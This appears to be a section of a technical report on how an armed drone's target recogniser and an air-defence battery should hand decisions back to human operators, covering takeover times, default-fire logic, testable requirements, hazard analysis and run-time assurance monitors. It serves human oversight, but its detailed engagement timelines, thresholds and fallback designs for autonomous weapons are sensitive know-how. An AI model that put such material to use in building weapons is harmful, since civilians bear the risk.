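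In comparisons within studies, holding a phone or other device slowed drivers' takeovers by 1.33 seconds on average, and drivers took over about a second faster the second time than the first. In a handful of studies, drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual alert.

Drivers took control 1.35 seconds later when they were given more time, probably because they used the extra time to check their mirrors and settle into position. A short takeover time can therefore reflect urgency more than good design. Some of the fastest responses were dangerous, with severe braking or steering.

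Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for taking back control. Many experiments use seven seconds, although the researchers who introduced that figure reported that drivers still had low awareness of the situation. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, each manufacturer's average time was between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. These drivers may have been expecting trouble, which would make the figures a poor guide to how quickly unprepared drivers take over.

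*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* modelled how many drones one person can supervise. The simulation included the time drones spend waiting while the operator turns to them, deals with others, or fails to notice that they need attention. Counting these waits cut the predicted number of drones by up to 67%, so a limit of 12 could fall to four. Failure to notice caused the most delay. This is a model's prediction, but it suggests that a drone may wait longer for the operator to notice a problem than for the operator to solve it.

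### Why the driving figures are a lower bound

In the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, timing usually stops when the driver turns the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by more than 10%. A car responds almost immediately, whereas an interceptor may need half a minute to reach its target. Zhang and colleagues add that the average times leave out participants who never responded.

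A driver taking back control also has an easier judgement to make than a military operator. A driver who sees a stationary truck knows what it is and only has to choose between braking and steering. An operator who takes over from a recogniser may see the same ambiguous track that it could not identify, and then has to find other evidence, such as a flight plan or a second radar.

However, a trained crew at its consoles might notice an alert sooner than the drivers did, because many of the drivers were reading or using a phone and a simulator poses no danger. But noticing the alert is a small part of the task. A requirement based on the driving average that allowed three seconds to judge an unfamiliar aircraft would be far too optimistic.

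### The latest moment to give up

Suppose a battery's radar detects an object 90 seconds before it would hit the base, and the recogniser immediately hands the decision to the operator. The times below are invented, but the same calculation works with measured ones.

| Step | Time taken | Time to impact afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 5 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Understand the situation | 25 seconds | 60 seconds |
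| Decide and launch | 20 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Interceptor reaches the object | 30 seconds | 10 seconds |

The operator has 10 seconds to spare. If the recogniser tries to classify the object for 15 seconds before returning "unknown", only 75 seconds remain. The interceptor would arrive five seconds after the impact, so the handover would come too late.

The latest moment for a handover follows from adding up the steps:

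latest handover = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect

Here the total is 5 + 25 + 20 + 30, or 80 seconds before impact. The recogniser can use only the first 10 seconds after detection. Those 10 seconds include any delay in the monitor, so a monitor that averages confidence over 12 seconds to avoid false alarms would be too slow.

The deadline also depends on speed and terrain. An object flying at 250 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in 80 seconds. If a ridge hides it until it is 15 kilometres away, the operator has only 60 seconds, which is too short to complete the steps even if the handover is instant. In such cases the battery needs a response that doesn't depend on a handover.

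### Why the slowest operators matter most

The table uses a single time for each step, but people's response times vary. As Zhang and colleagues point out, collision risk depends on the slowest responses, not the average one. A crew that averages 45 seconds but exceeds 60 in one case in five is worse for this battery than a crew that averages 50 and exceeds 60 in one case in fifty.

Takeover times are typically skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. In the 14 driving studies that reported both figures, the mean was about 1.123 times the median. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has this kind of tail, the standard deviation of their logarithms is

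σ = √(2 × ln 1.123) = 0.48

Suppose the operator's three steps take 50 seconds on average and vary in the same way. The median is then about 45 seconds, but 27% of takeovers last longer than the 60 seconds available before the interceptor must launch, and about 5% last longer than 98 seconds. To give 95% of operators enough time, the system would have to hand over control 128 seconds before impact, which is 38 seconds before the radar detects the object.

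With the 15-second delay, about half of the takeovers would be too late. Trained crews may be more consistent than the drivers, or may vary more because their task is harder, so a programme would have to measure its own operators. But a time budget comfortably longer than the average takeover can still be too short more than a quarter of the time.

Handing back control in time is harder when two objects are uncertain at once, because the operator usually has to finish with one before starting on the other. Jamming can easily cause this by making the recogniser's output uncertain for every track in the same few seconds.

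### Ways to gain time

Some systems can delay the handover. If the example drone is about to leave its operating envelope, it can circle over open country until the operator is ready to fly it. An air-defence battery cannot delay an incoming missile, but a longer-range radar would detect it earlier. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend that car makers concentrate on longer-range sensors, so that drivers have enough time to take over.

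The recogniser can warn the operator that a track is doubtful while it is still trying to identify it. If the warning comes 90 seconds before impact, the operator will understand the situation by 60 seconds. The system can then keep trying to identify the track and hand over as late as 50 seconds before impact instead of 80, because only the decision and the interceptor's flight remain.

Some evidence suggests that warnings help. Pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's study had fewer stalls when they could see the aid's confidence change, and in a few driving studies people took over about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. But if the recogniser resolves most doubtful tracks by itself, operators may learn to ignore the warnings. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers could mistake very early takeover requests for false alarms. Errors made with high confidence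 would still trigger no warning.

The warning should also be unmistakable. Bainbridge observed that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the situation is out of control, and argued that automatic systems should "fail obviously". An operator can easily miss one confidence score drifting from 0.9 to 0.7 among a dozen other numbers, so an alarm that sounds when the score falls to a fixed level would be better.

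Control could be handed back one function at a time. The operator could take over only identification, while the battery continues to track the object and calculate when to launch. The operator then has less to understand and fewer actions to perform. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored such intermediate arrangements in a simulated control task, as a way to keep operators involved. It does not establish how much time, if any, they would save in air defence. Dividing the work also adds the risk that a check is missed because the operator relies on the software to do it and the software is set up to leave it to the operator. Bainbridge stressed that people must know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

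**Keeping the operator active.** Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impossible. A battery's crew could identify some routine air traffic before seeing the recogniser's answer, and rehearse attacks on a simulator. Endsley and Kiris's findings support this, since people who work through the information themselves should keep more of it in mind. Driving studies in which people took over faster the second time are weaker support, because they show the effect of practice within one experiment, not months later.

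Requiring operators to keep a log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also advised against deliberately making the automation fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it.

**A default action.** None of these measures helps if the operator has fainted, left the console or frozen. The system therefore needs an action to take if nobody has responded by a fixed time. The right action depends on who would be at risk, as with any safe state. Bainbridge thought failures that unfold within a few seconds needed a reliable automatic response. If nobody could provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she advised against building the process.

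A default makes a late handover less harmful, because the operator can improve the outcome but the system doesn't depend on the operator acting. If the battery fires by default 30 seconds before impact, the operator has until then to stop it. But this changes the operator's job from ordering an attack to vetoing one. In a simulation where one person managed four highly autonomous aircraft, the most automated arrangement, in which the operator stepped in only for exceptions, performed best on several measures. It also had more cases of an aircraft destroying a friendly target by mistake.

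A programme should probably combine these measures, so that the default is acceptable even if the operator does nothing, and an early warning gives the operator a real chance to improve on it. A louder or vibrating alarm is worth adding because it is cheap, but it can shorten only the five seconds the operator takes to notice.

### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The US armed forces are considering a similar change in the operator's role for targeting in general. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had revised its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but not public, and the latest public edition is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

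According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting says that humans initiate actions in current systems. It expects a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

The change matters when the operator is too slow. If a human must initiate each attack, an operator who needs 70 seconds when only 60 are available loses the chance to attack, but if the AI initiates it and the human monitors, the same delay lets the attack go ahead, whether or not the target is correct. Like firing despite doubt, letting an attack go ahead by default is easier to justify for a battery defending a barracks than for a drone looking for launchers.

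Monitoring also gives people a task they do badly. An officer who approves AI-initiated strikes all day, nearly all of them correct, is like Bainbridge's plant operator, who has to stay alert for faults that rarely occur. In September, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026).

The Pentagon disputes that it is removing people from these decisions. An official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports that US commanders distinguish between AI that supports the sequence of steps leading to a strike and AI that controls it. The chapter and the officials can both be right, since the chapter describes future systems and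 the officials describe present ones. But the distinction between support and control depends on how much time the officer has to intervene. If the software starts an attack and the officer has ten seconds to object, the software controls the outcome in most cases, whatever its formal role.

### Does an impossible handover only shift the blame?

Critics can argue that a handover protects the manufacturer more than the base. If the system returns "unknown" 75 seconds before impact and the operator fails, the record still shows that a human was in control. The rules allow this. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law holds commanders responsible for targeting decisions but sets no explicit limit on where in the process they can use AI. The revised doctrine also holds commanders responsible even when they use automated tools.

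Official policies on human involvement don't settle how much time a person needs. According to a comparison on The Cove, an Australian Army site, the United States requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement, Britain calls for "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO calls for clear human responsibility. None of these phrases specifies a minimum time, so an official could claim that a handover leaving the operator ten seconds meets any of the standards.

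One reply is that the commander who positioned the battery behind a ridge, and the officials who approved it, can reasonably answer for a handover that was bound to fail, because they could have calculated the time budget months earlier. The operator would then answer only for decisions there was time to make. This is fair if the calculation exists and the commander has seen it. Otherwise the commander may be as badly placed as the operator to answer for the failure.

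Another reply is that an unreliable handover is better than none. In the example, about half of the operators would decide in time even with the 15-second delay. That is a good reason to alert operators, but not to count them as a safeguard, because reviewers who assume that a person will catch the recogniser's doubtful cases may accept a worse recogniser or a more dangerous default.

The objection therefore applies to handovers that nobody has timed and to those that come after the latest useful moment. It does not apply to all handovers, because an operator with several minutes and a second source of evidence can often resolve what the network could not. For the battery, the operator would be too slow in 27 of every 100 handovers made at 90 seconds, and reviewers should judge the default action by what it would do in those 27 cases.

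## How is a requirement for unsure or degraded behaviour written?

A confidence threshold or handover deadline binds a developer only if it appears in the system's requirements in words that testers can check. For example, no trial could show whether a drone complies with the requirement "The drone shall seek operator input when unsure", which resembles the duty in the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09.

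### Why testers cannot check the simple version

Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues (2009), in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, call a requirement untestable if nobody can prove it true or false once the system exists. Suppose the example drone labels a crane truck "launcher" with a confidence of 0.93 and attacks without asking. A tester could argue that a system with a 7% chance of error was unsure. The developer could reply that 0.93 is nearly certain, and the wording of the requirement wouldn't settle the argument.

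The requirement doesn't specify when the drone must seek input, so a drone that sent its request after launching its missile would still have sought input. It also doesn't specify whether one missed request in 10,000 is a breach.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". Its example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers may write too many rules and produce ones that conflict (never touch an object, but grasp the tool) or a list of objects to avoid that can never be complete. Or they may delete every rule that looks untestable and leave the designer with almost no requirements to work from. Listing every vehicle the drone must refuse to label would be the first mistake.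 The bare duty to seek input is an example of the second.

### Building a testable sentence

Mavin's team worked on engine controls at Rolls-Royce and devised a few sentence patterns for requirements. Their pattern for unwanted behaviour is "If [trigger], then the [system] shall [response]", and a "while" clause can limit it to a particular state. They gave unwanted behaviour its own pattern because, in their experience, it was a major source of omissions in early requirements.

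Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, are one example. The control system must deploy them on command on the ground but block the same command in flight. A drone's requirements also need to take account of the phase of the mission, because losing the radio link is a nuisance on the runway but a serious problem during an attack.

The duty to seek input can be rebuilt in this form, one part at a time:

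| Part | Wording for the example drone |
|---|---|
| Conditions | While the drone is searching inside its operating envelope, |
| Trigger | if the confidence in a vehicle's label is 0.95 or lower, |
| Response | then the recogniser shall return "unknown" |
| Deadline | within 100 milliseconds of receiving the frame, |
| Permitted failure rate | in at least 99.9% of cases, |
| Statistical confidence | which testers shall demonstrate at the 95% level. |

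The trigger comes from Chow's rule, with a loss of 100 for an error and 5 for a deferral. Testers can read the confidence in the drone's log, so they can check whether the drone followed the rule even if its network is badly calibrated. The requirement needs separate limits to cover whether the threshold stops the right vehicles.

Unlike a requirement to seek input, the response works without an operator or a radio link. The drone can still send the picture to the operator when the link is good enough.

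A deadline needs a defined starting point, which here is the arrival of the frame. A truck at 40 kilometres an hour moves about 1.1 metres in 100 milliseconds. The five-network ensemble described earlier takes about 124 milliseconds, so a drone that waited for it would miss the 100-millisecond deadline. The drone can meet the deadline by returning "unknown" first and replacing it with a label only after all five networks have finished.

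To demonstrate a 99.9% success rate at the 95% confidence level, testers need 2,995 independent cases without a failure. A test bench that replays recorded frames at 30 a second could run that many in under two minutes. The test takes little effort because it checks only that the software obeys the threshold, so nobody has to establish what the vehicles were.

Mavin's pattern has no separate place for a deadline or a failure rate. *Requirements Engineering I* (Glinz, 2019) gives a template with an optional "restriction" at the end. In its example, a system has 100 milliseconds to send the unlock command to a turnstile. A programme could put the deadline there and the failure-rate statistics in a linked test clause, which would keep the main sentence short.

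The evidence for the pattern is favourable but limited. When Mavin and colleagues rewrote one section of an engine certification standard, they eliminated five of the eight kinds of problem they were counting. But the section was short, and they had devised the patterns themselves. Using the pattern also doesn't ensure that the numbers in a requirement are well chosen.

### A set of requirements for the example drone

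The following requirements are for the armed version of the drone. The numbers are illustrative, and a real programme would have to justify each one.

| | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Threshold | While the drone is inside its operating envelope, if the confidence in a vehicle's label is 0.95 or lower, then the recogniser shall return "unknown" within 100 milliseconds. |
| 2. Other doubts | If the distance score exceeds its limit, a sensor check fails or the drone is outside its envelope, then the recogniser shall return "unknown" within 100 milliseconds, whatever the confidence. |
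| 3. Fire control | While a vehicle's label is "unknown", the recogniser shall not pass the vehicle to fire control. |
| 4. Coverage | While the drone is inside its envelope, the recogniser shall label at least 80% of the vehicles in view. |
| 5. Selective error | While the drone is inside its envelope, at most 2% of the labels it returns shall be wrong. |
| 6. Civilian vehicles | The recogniser shall give a military label to at most 1% of civilian vehicles. |
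| 7. Display | When the recogniser returns "unknown", the operator's screen shall show "unknown" and the monitor's reason within one second, without a probability or a suggestion to engage. |
| 8. Safe state | If a trigger in the next table occurs, then the drone shall respond as the table specifies. |
| 9. Handover | If the planned route leaves the envelope, then the drone shall alert the operator at least 100 seconds before the boundary. If the operator has not taken control by then, the drone shall circle inside the envelope. |

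The handover figure assumes that operators take as long as the air-defence crew in the earlier example, 95% of whom were ready within 98 seconds. At 25 metres a second, the drone would have to give the alert 2.5 kilometres before the boundary.

The safe states follow the same pattern, with one example trigger for each phase:

| While the drone is… | If… | Then it shall… | Within |
|---|---|---|---|
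| On the ground | a self-test fails | stay still with the missile locked | 1 second |
| Flying to the target area | the link is silent for 30 seconds | turn back to base | 5 seconds |
| Searching | the lens check fails | lock the missile and leave the area | 5 seconds |
| Attacking, before launch | the link is silent for 2 seconds | hold fire and climb away | 0.5 seconds |
| Attacking, after launch | the operator orders an abort | steer the missile to an empty spot | 2 seconds |
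| Returning | satellite navigation fails | head for the nearest recovery point it can find without it | 10 seconds |

A complete specification would have one sentence for each trigger in each phase, so five triggers and six phases would require 30 sentences. It would also need a rule for which response takes priority when two triggers occur together.

The Department of Defense guidebook advises specifying what a system should do, not how, unless the method is itself a requirement. By that standard, the 0.95 threshold in requirement 1 is questionable. An overconfident network might need a threshold of 0.98 to keep its errors below 2%, and its developer should be free to choose that. But a fixed threshold lets testers check each decision. A sensible compromise is to let the developer propose the threshold and then freeze it at acceptance.

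### Why one limit is not enough

A developer can satisfy any single limit on errors, abstentions or calibration with a useless system. Take the improved network from the earlier trial, which labelled 920 of 1,000 vehicles correctly:

| Behaviour | Limit it satisfies | Result under the other limits |
|---|---|---|
| Return "unknown" for every vehicle | Selective error, because there are no answers to be wrong | Coverage is 0% |
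| Label every vehicle | Coverage, at 100% | Selective error is 8% |
| Report a confidence of 0.92 for every vehicle | Calibration, with an expected calibration error of zero | Coverage is 0%, because 0.92 is below the threshold |

Coverage and selective error together rule out all three, but gaps remain. If coverage means the share of *detected* vehicles that receive a label, a developer can raise it by making the detector ignore difficult ones. If the drone detects 850 of the 1,000 vehicles on the range and labels 700, its coverage is 82% of detected vehicles but only 70% of all vehicles. Requirement 4 therefore bases coverage on the number of vehicles in view, which testers must establish independently.

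The requirements also need to discourage unnecessary use of the safe states. A drone that flew home at every brief interruption of its link would comply with the second table but never finish a mission. The programme could, for example, limit unnecessary returns to one per 100 flight hours.

Requirement 4 applies only inside the operating envelope, so that it does not push the drone to guess over unfamiliar terrain.

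Published military specifications with clauses like these are hard to find. Counter-IED Report's *RFI* carries a US Army request for information about software that recognises explosive hazards during autonomous breaching operations. The Army wants software that saves operators considerable work, finds at least as large a share of the hazards as trained operators do, and raises no more false alarms. A human baseline is a good way to avoid setting an arbitrary threshold, if testers measure the operators and the software under the same conditions.

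But these two measures don't specify how to count an "unknown". If it counts as a detection, the developer can raise the software's score by having it return "unknown" for every odd-shaped rock. If it counts as a miss, the developer has a reason to make the software guess. A request for information comes early in procurement, and a later contract could settle this by counting "unknown" results separately and limiting their share of all results.

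### Do 16 errors in 800 answers prove a 2% error rate?

In the earlier trial, the drone labelled 800 vehicles and got 16 wrong, an error rate of 2%. The upper bound on its true error rate was about 3.7%, because the calculation allowed for developers trying ten thresholds. If they fix the threshold before the trial, the same calculation gives about 3.0% at the 95% level. The trial would then support "at most 3%" but not "at most 2%".

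To demonstrate an error rate of no more than 2% in a trial of 800 answers, the drone may make at most nine errors. A drone with a true error rate of 1% would pass that trial only about 72% of the time. With 1,600 answers, the limit is 22 errors and the same drone would pass about 94% of the time. The developer therefore has to aim for roughly half the permitted error rate, and the contract should state the number of errors allowed.

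Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, give a stricter example, in which a car must not miss a stop sign in more than 0.2% of cases, at a statistical confidence of 99.99%. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149.

The paper then drops the assumptions that every test image is labelled correctly and that the car always stays within the conditions it was designed for. If 0.1% of the test images have the wrong label, the limit falls from 149 misses to 64, because each labelling mistake might hide a real failure. If the car spends some time outside its design conditions, the paper assumes that the recogniser fails every time there, since nobody can test a representative sample of all other conditions.

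That assumption is harsh for the drone. Suppose 1% of its labels are for vehicles outside its operating envelope, and all of those are wrong. To keep the total at 2%, the error rate inside the envelope can be at most

(0.02 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) ≈ 1.0%

The drone is then allowed only three errors in 800 answers instead of nine. If 2% of its labels came from outside the envelope, no test result could show that the drone complies. Developers would have to reduce that share, for example with a monitor that detects when the drone has left the envelope.

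Kläs and colleagues count a monitor in this calculation only if someone can estimate how often it works. A position check meets this condition. In their example, half the out-of-scope cases occur because the car has left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of those. They also recommend software that recognises unfamiliar images, but consider it questionable to assign it a detection rate, because a rate measured on some unfamiliar objects may not hold for others. This is consistent with the radar results, where a threshold's performance changed with the choice of unknown vehicles.

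### Finding missing triggers

The set above covers only the problems its writers thought of. Hazard analysis is a systematic search for others. One method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a failure to control a system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. In the four steps described in the Department of Defense guidebook, analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the system as a set of controllers with their commands and feedback, look for commands that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause those commands.

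A command can be unsafe in four ways. For the command "pass this vehicle to fire control", they might be:

| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The recogniser withholds a launcher that is about to fire on friendly troops. |
| Given when unsafe | The recogniser passes on a crane truck with a confident wrong label. |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The recogniser passes on a vehicle before the ensemble has finished. |
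| Applied for too long or too short a time | Fire control keeps a vehicle after its label has changed to "unknown". |

The last example shows a gap in the requirements. Requirement 3 stops the recogniser from passing on an "unknown" vehicle, but does not make it withdraw one it passed on earlier. If two trucks cross paths and the confidence drops, the drone could still attack. The missing requirement is "If the label of a vehicle held by fire control changes to 'unknown', then the recogniser shall withdraw the vehicle within 100 milliseconds."

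The guidebook cites a case study by Bowers and Thomas (2023), in which experts applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the experts found another 50 safety-critical issues, including ambiguous procedures for handing control between the network and a person. The test team made 49 changes to its flight procedures. This is only one case, and other experts might have found different issues, since the guidebook warns that results depend on the analysts' skill. Still, it is good evidence that routine reviews miss triggers.

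MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, is useful for ranking hazards by probability, which STPA doesn't do. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) adapts the standard's definitions. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a mishap is the harmful event, and risk combines the mishap's severity with its probability. For the drone, a vehicle that stays with fire control after losing its label is a hazard, and a strike on a civilian truck is the mishap. Because the severity is so high, the new requirement deserves testing before, say, the one about the display.

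The probability is harder to supply. According to Kläs's team, safety standards set no probability targets for software because software fails systematically, meaning that the same input in the same state always gives the same output. They argue that targets still make sense for neural networks, since faults almost certainly remain and testers can estimate how often inputs will trigger them. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how closely the test inputs match the real ones.

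### Uncertainty wrappers

A trigger based on the network's own confidence is unreliable if the network is overconfident. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes a separate component that estimates how likely the network is to be wrong. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) explains that this wrapper treats the network as a black box and uses conditions such as rain, distance or a dirty lens. A decision tree sorts test cases into groups with similar error rates, and a fresh set of representative cases gives the rate for each group. The wrapper reports an upper bound on that rate at a chosen level of statistical confidence. A second part uses information such as the system's position to check whether it is outside its intended scope.

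Suppose one group of the drone's test cases contains vehicles closer than two kilometres in clear air, with four errors in 1,000 cases. The observed error rate is 0.4%, and the upper bound at the 95% level is about 0.9%. Another group contains more distant vehicles in dust, with eight errors in 200 cases. The observed rate of 4% would satisfy a limit of 5%, but the upper bound is about 7%. A drone with a wrapper would therefore answer for the nearer vehicles in clear air and return "unknown" for the more distant ones in dust until testers had collected more cases.

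This suits a written requirement because the trigger already includes the statistical margin and an operator can understand the reason for it. But every vehicle in a group gets the same figure. A crane truck one kilometre away in clear air would get the same 0.9% as a real launcher, so the drone would still need its distance score.

The estimates also jump at the boundaries between groups, such as when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, an example given by Gerber and colleagues. They tried five smoother methods on simulated street scenes. Random forests, which average many decision trees, looked most promising on the Brier score, but all five methods were slower and harder to interpret. Sharp boundaries may be worth keeping for acceptance testing, because testers can check each group separately.

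### Requirements for transferring control

Wrappers help determine when the drone should stop relying on its network, but not how it should give up control. TS 8200, a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems (ISO/IEC, 2024), covers whether people can observe a system's state, how control passes from one party to another and what resources that takes, and how the system should react to uncertainty during the transfer.

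The last topic points to another gap, because Requirement 9 does not cover a link that fails just as the operator takes over. The drone may then have released the controls before the operator has received them. An added sentence could fix this: "While control is passing to the operator, the drone shall keep flying itself until it has received a control input and confirmed it." TS 8200 is a framework for all kinds of organisations, so a weapons programme would still have to choose its own times and failure rates.

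### Who sets the threshold, and can a commander change it?

The threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a deferral, and no one person knows everything needed to set it. Developers know how accurate the network is, commanders know how much a missed launcher matters, and the officials who approve a weapon are accountable for its risk to civilians. The guidebook recommends documenting the risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, which suggests that the approving officials should make the final decision, with advice from developers and commanders.

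There is a good argument for letting commanders change it later. A unit under rocket fire loses more from a missed launcher than one on a quiet border, and a battery that keeps its wartime threshold after a ceasefire might fire at an airliner. But a commander cannot see from the number alone what a change will do. The drone's trial might have given these results:

| Threshold | Labels per 1,000 vehicles | Wrong labels | Selective error | Deferrals per minute |
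|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 880 | 28 | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 2.4 |
| 0.98 | 650 | 6 | 0.9% | 4.2 |

Lowering the threshold to 0.90 adds 80 labels, 12 of them wrong. Raising it to 0.98 would not necessarily be safer, because cases would arrive faster than the three a minute that the operator can review. The queue would grow without limit, and the operator might start approving cases without looking at them.

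The best arrangement is probably a short list of settings, each with its own trial results. A commander could choose among them, and the system would record who changed the setting and when. Any other value would need approval from the officials who accepted the original risk. If commanders could choose any value from 0 to 1, one under pressure could select a setting that nobody had tested.

### What a model update does to the evidence

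Test results apply only to the version of the network that was tested. Retraining changes the weights and therefore the confidence scores, so a score of 0.95 may no longer correspond to the same chance of error. For example, an update might correct 50 of the old network's errors per 1,000 vehicles and introduce 30 new ones, lowering the error rate without a threshold from 8% to 6%. But if ten of the new errors have a confidence above the 0.95 threshold and the old high-confidence errors remain, selective error (the error rate among classifications above the threshold) rises from 2% to more than 3%.

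Kapusta and colleagues, several of whom work in the Pentagon's chief AI office, argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it. They call for new validation at regular intervals or after particular events. Those events should include an update to the recogniser, a new temperature, a new camera and a switch to 8-bit numbers.

The guidebook recommends isolating safety-critical software from the rest, so that changes to other parts need less testing. If a separate program controls the missile lock and the lost-link timer, their test results still hold after the network is updated. The results for coverage, selective error and civilian vehicles no longer hold, because they depend directly on the network.

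Repeating a trial of 2,000 vehicles for every update would be slow, so a test organisation could keep a hidden bank of labelled images and run each new version on it. This takes only computing time, but the images become outdated as the enemy's equipment changes. Repeated attempts also make a pass weaker evidence. A network whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing one trial at the 95% level. If a developer submits 20 such versions, each tested on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. The requirement should therefore limit the number of attempts or raise the standard of evidence for each new one.

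## How can the fallback be tested before it is needed?

The example drone may need its fallback on only a few missions in a hundred, so ordinary trials rarely trigger it. Testers have to deliberately create the conditions that trigger it. Designers can help by building the fallback from parts simple enough to test.

### Run-time assurance

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the parts of the run-time assurance design that the Pentagon's test guidance also presents. A primary controller, which may be a neural network or a person, proposes each command. If a monitor finds the command would lead to danger, switching logic gives control to a backup controller, which performs a simple manoeuvre. The version that switches completely from one controller to the other is called Simplex. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for uncrewed aircraft,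 uses this design and allows several backups, such as one to avoid the ground and another to avoid no-fly zones.

The monitor and backup do not depend on how the primary controller works, so developers do not have to verify them again after retraining the controller's network. Hobbs and colleagues caution that programmes still need some confidence in the primary controller.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent the accident. Suppose the example drone is flying at 25 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area. Banked at 30 degrees, it turns in a circle with a radius of about 110 metres. If it takes two seconds to detect the problem and roll into the turn, it covers another 50 metres, so it must begin to react at least 160 metres before the edge. With a tailwind of 10 metres a second, that distance rises to about 260 metres.

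Designers can fix such a margin in advance, or have the drone simulate its escape turn several times a second and start the turn when the simulated path gets too close to the edge. The simulation can account for wind, but becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. The turn must also end somewhere the drone can safely stay, such as a circular path well inside the area.

This works because the drone can measure its position and speed, and the physics of a turn is well understood. No similar calculation shows that a crane truck isn't a launcher. Run-time assurance can keep the missile locked while the drone is outside the permitted area, but detecting unfamiliar vehicles still requires a statistical monitor, such as a distance score, which will miss some.

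### A fallback with a service record

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on fighters since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path an F-16 would follow if it pulled up now and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Because the primary controller is the pilot, Auto GCAS's record is evidence about monitors and backups, not neural networks.

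In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover, but an unconscious pilot could not take control. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves, involving 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths caused by flying a working aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin and the laboratory both helped develop the system. A count of saves can't confirm the 98% figure, because it leaves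 out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

The developers ranked preventing collisions last among their three main requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so.

Researchers ran a flight study in 1995 to find out how late the system should act. Pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated the timing and their anxiety. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. An automatic pull-up later than that would not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted. A drone programme could use a similar trial to find out when operators consider a fallback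 premature.

Auto GCAS relies on GPS and its terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, and its requirements forbid it to act when a supporting subsystem has failed. Without that rule, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground. But the rule also means that a fault can remove the protection just when the pilot needs it.

A fatal F-16 crash in Michigan in December 2020 shows how even a simple monitor can fail when it is needed. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation, at night and in bad weather, after the aircraft's GPS had lost its satellites. The jet had no collision avoidance system, only a warning function that relied on a radar altimeter under the fuselage. The altimeter could not read the ground in the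 steep, banked dive, so the pilot would have received no warning. Testers should therefore check a monitor in the conditions that make it necessary, as well as in level flight with every sensor working.

### The failure chain

Suppose the example drone leaves its operating envelope on 2% of missions, the monitor misses 20% of those exits, and the response fails 1% of the time when the monitor triggers it. The probability that a mission ends in an unhandled exit is

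0.02 × (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01) = 0.00416

or about one mission in 240. Improving each part has a different effect:

| Change | Missions with an unhandled exit |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 240 |
| The response never fails | 1 in 250 |
| The monitor misses 10% of exits instead of 20% | 1 in 460 |
| The drone leaves its envelope on 1% of missions instead of 2% | 1 in 480 |

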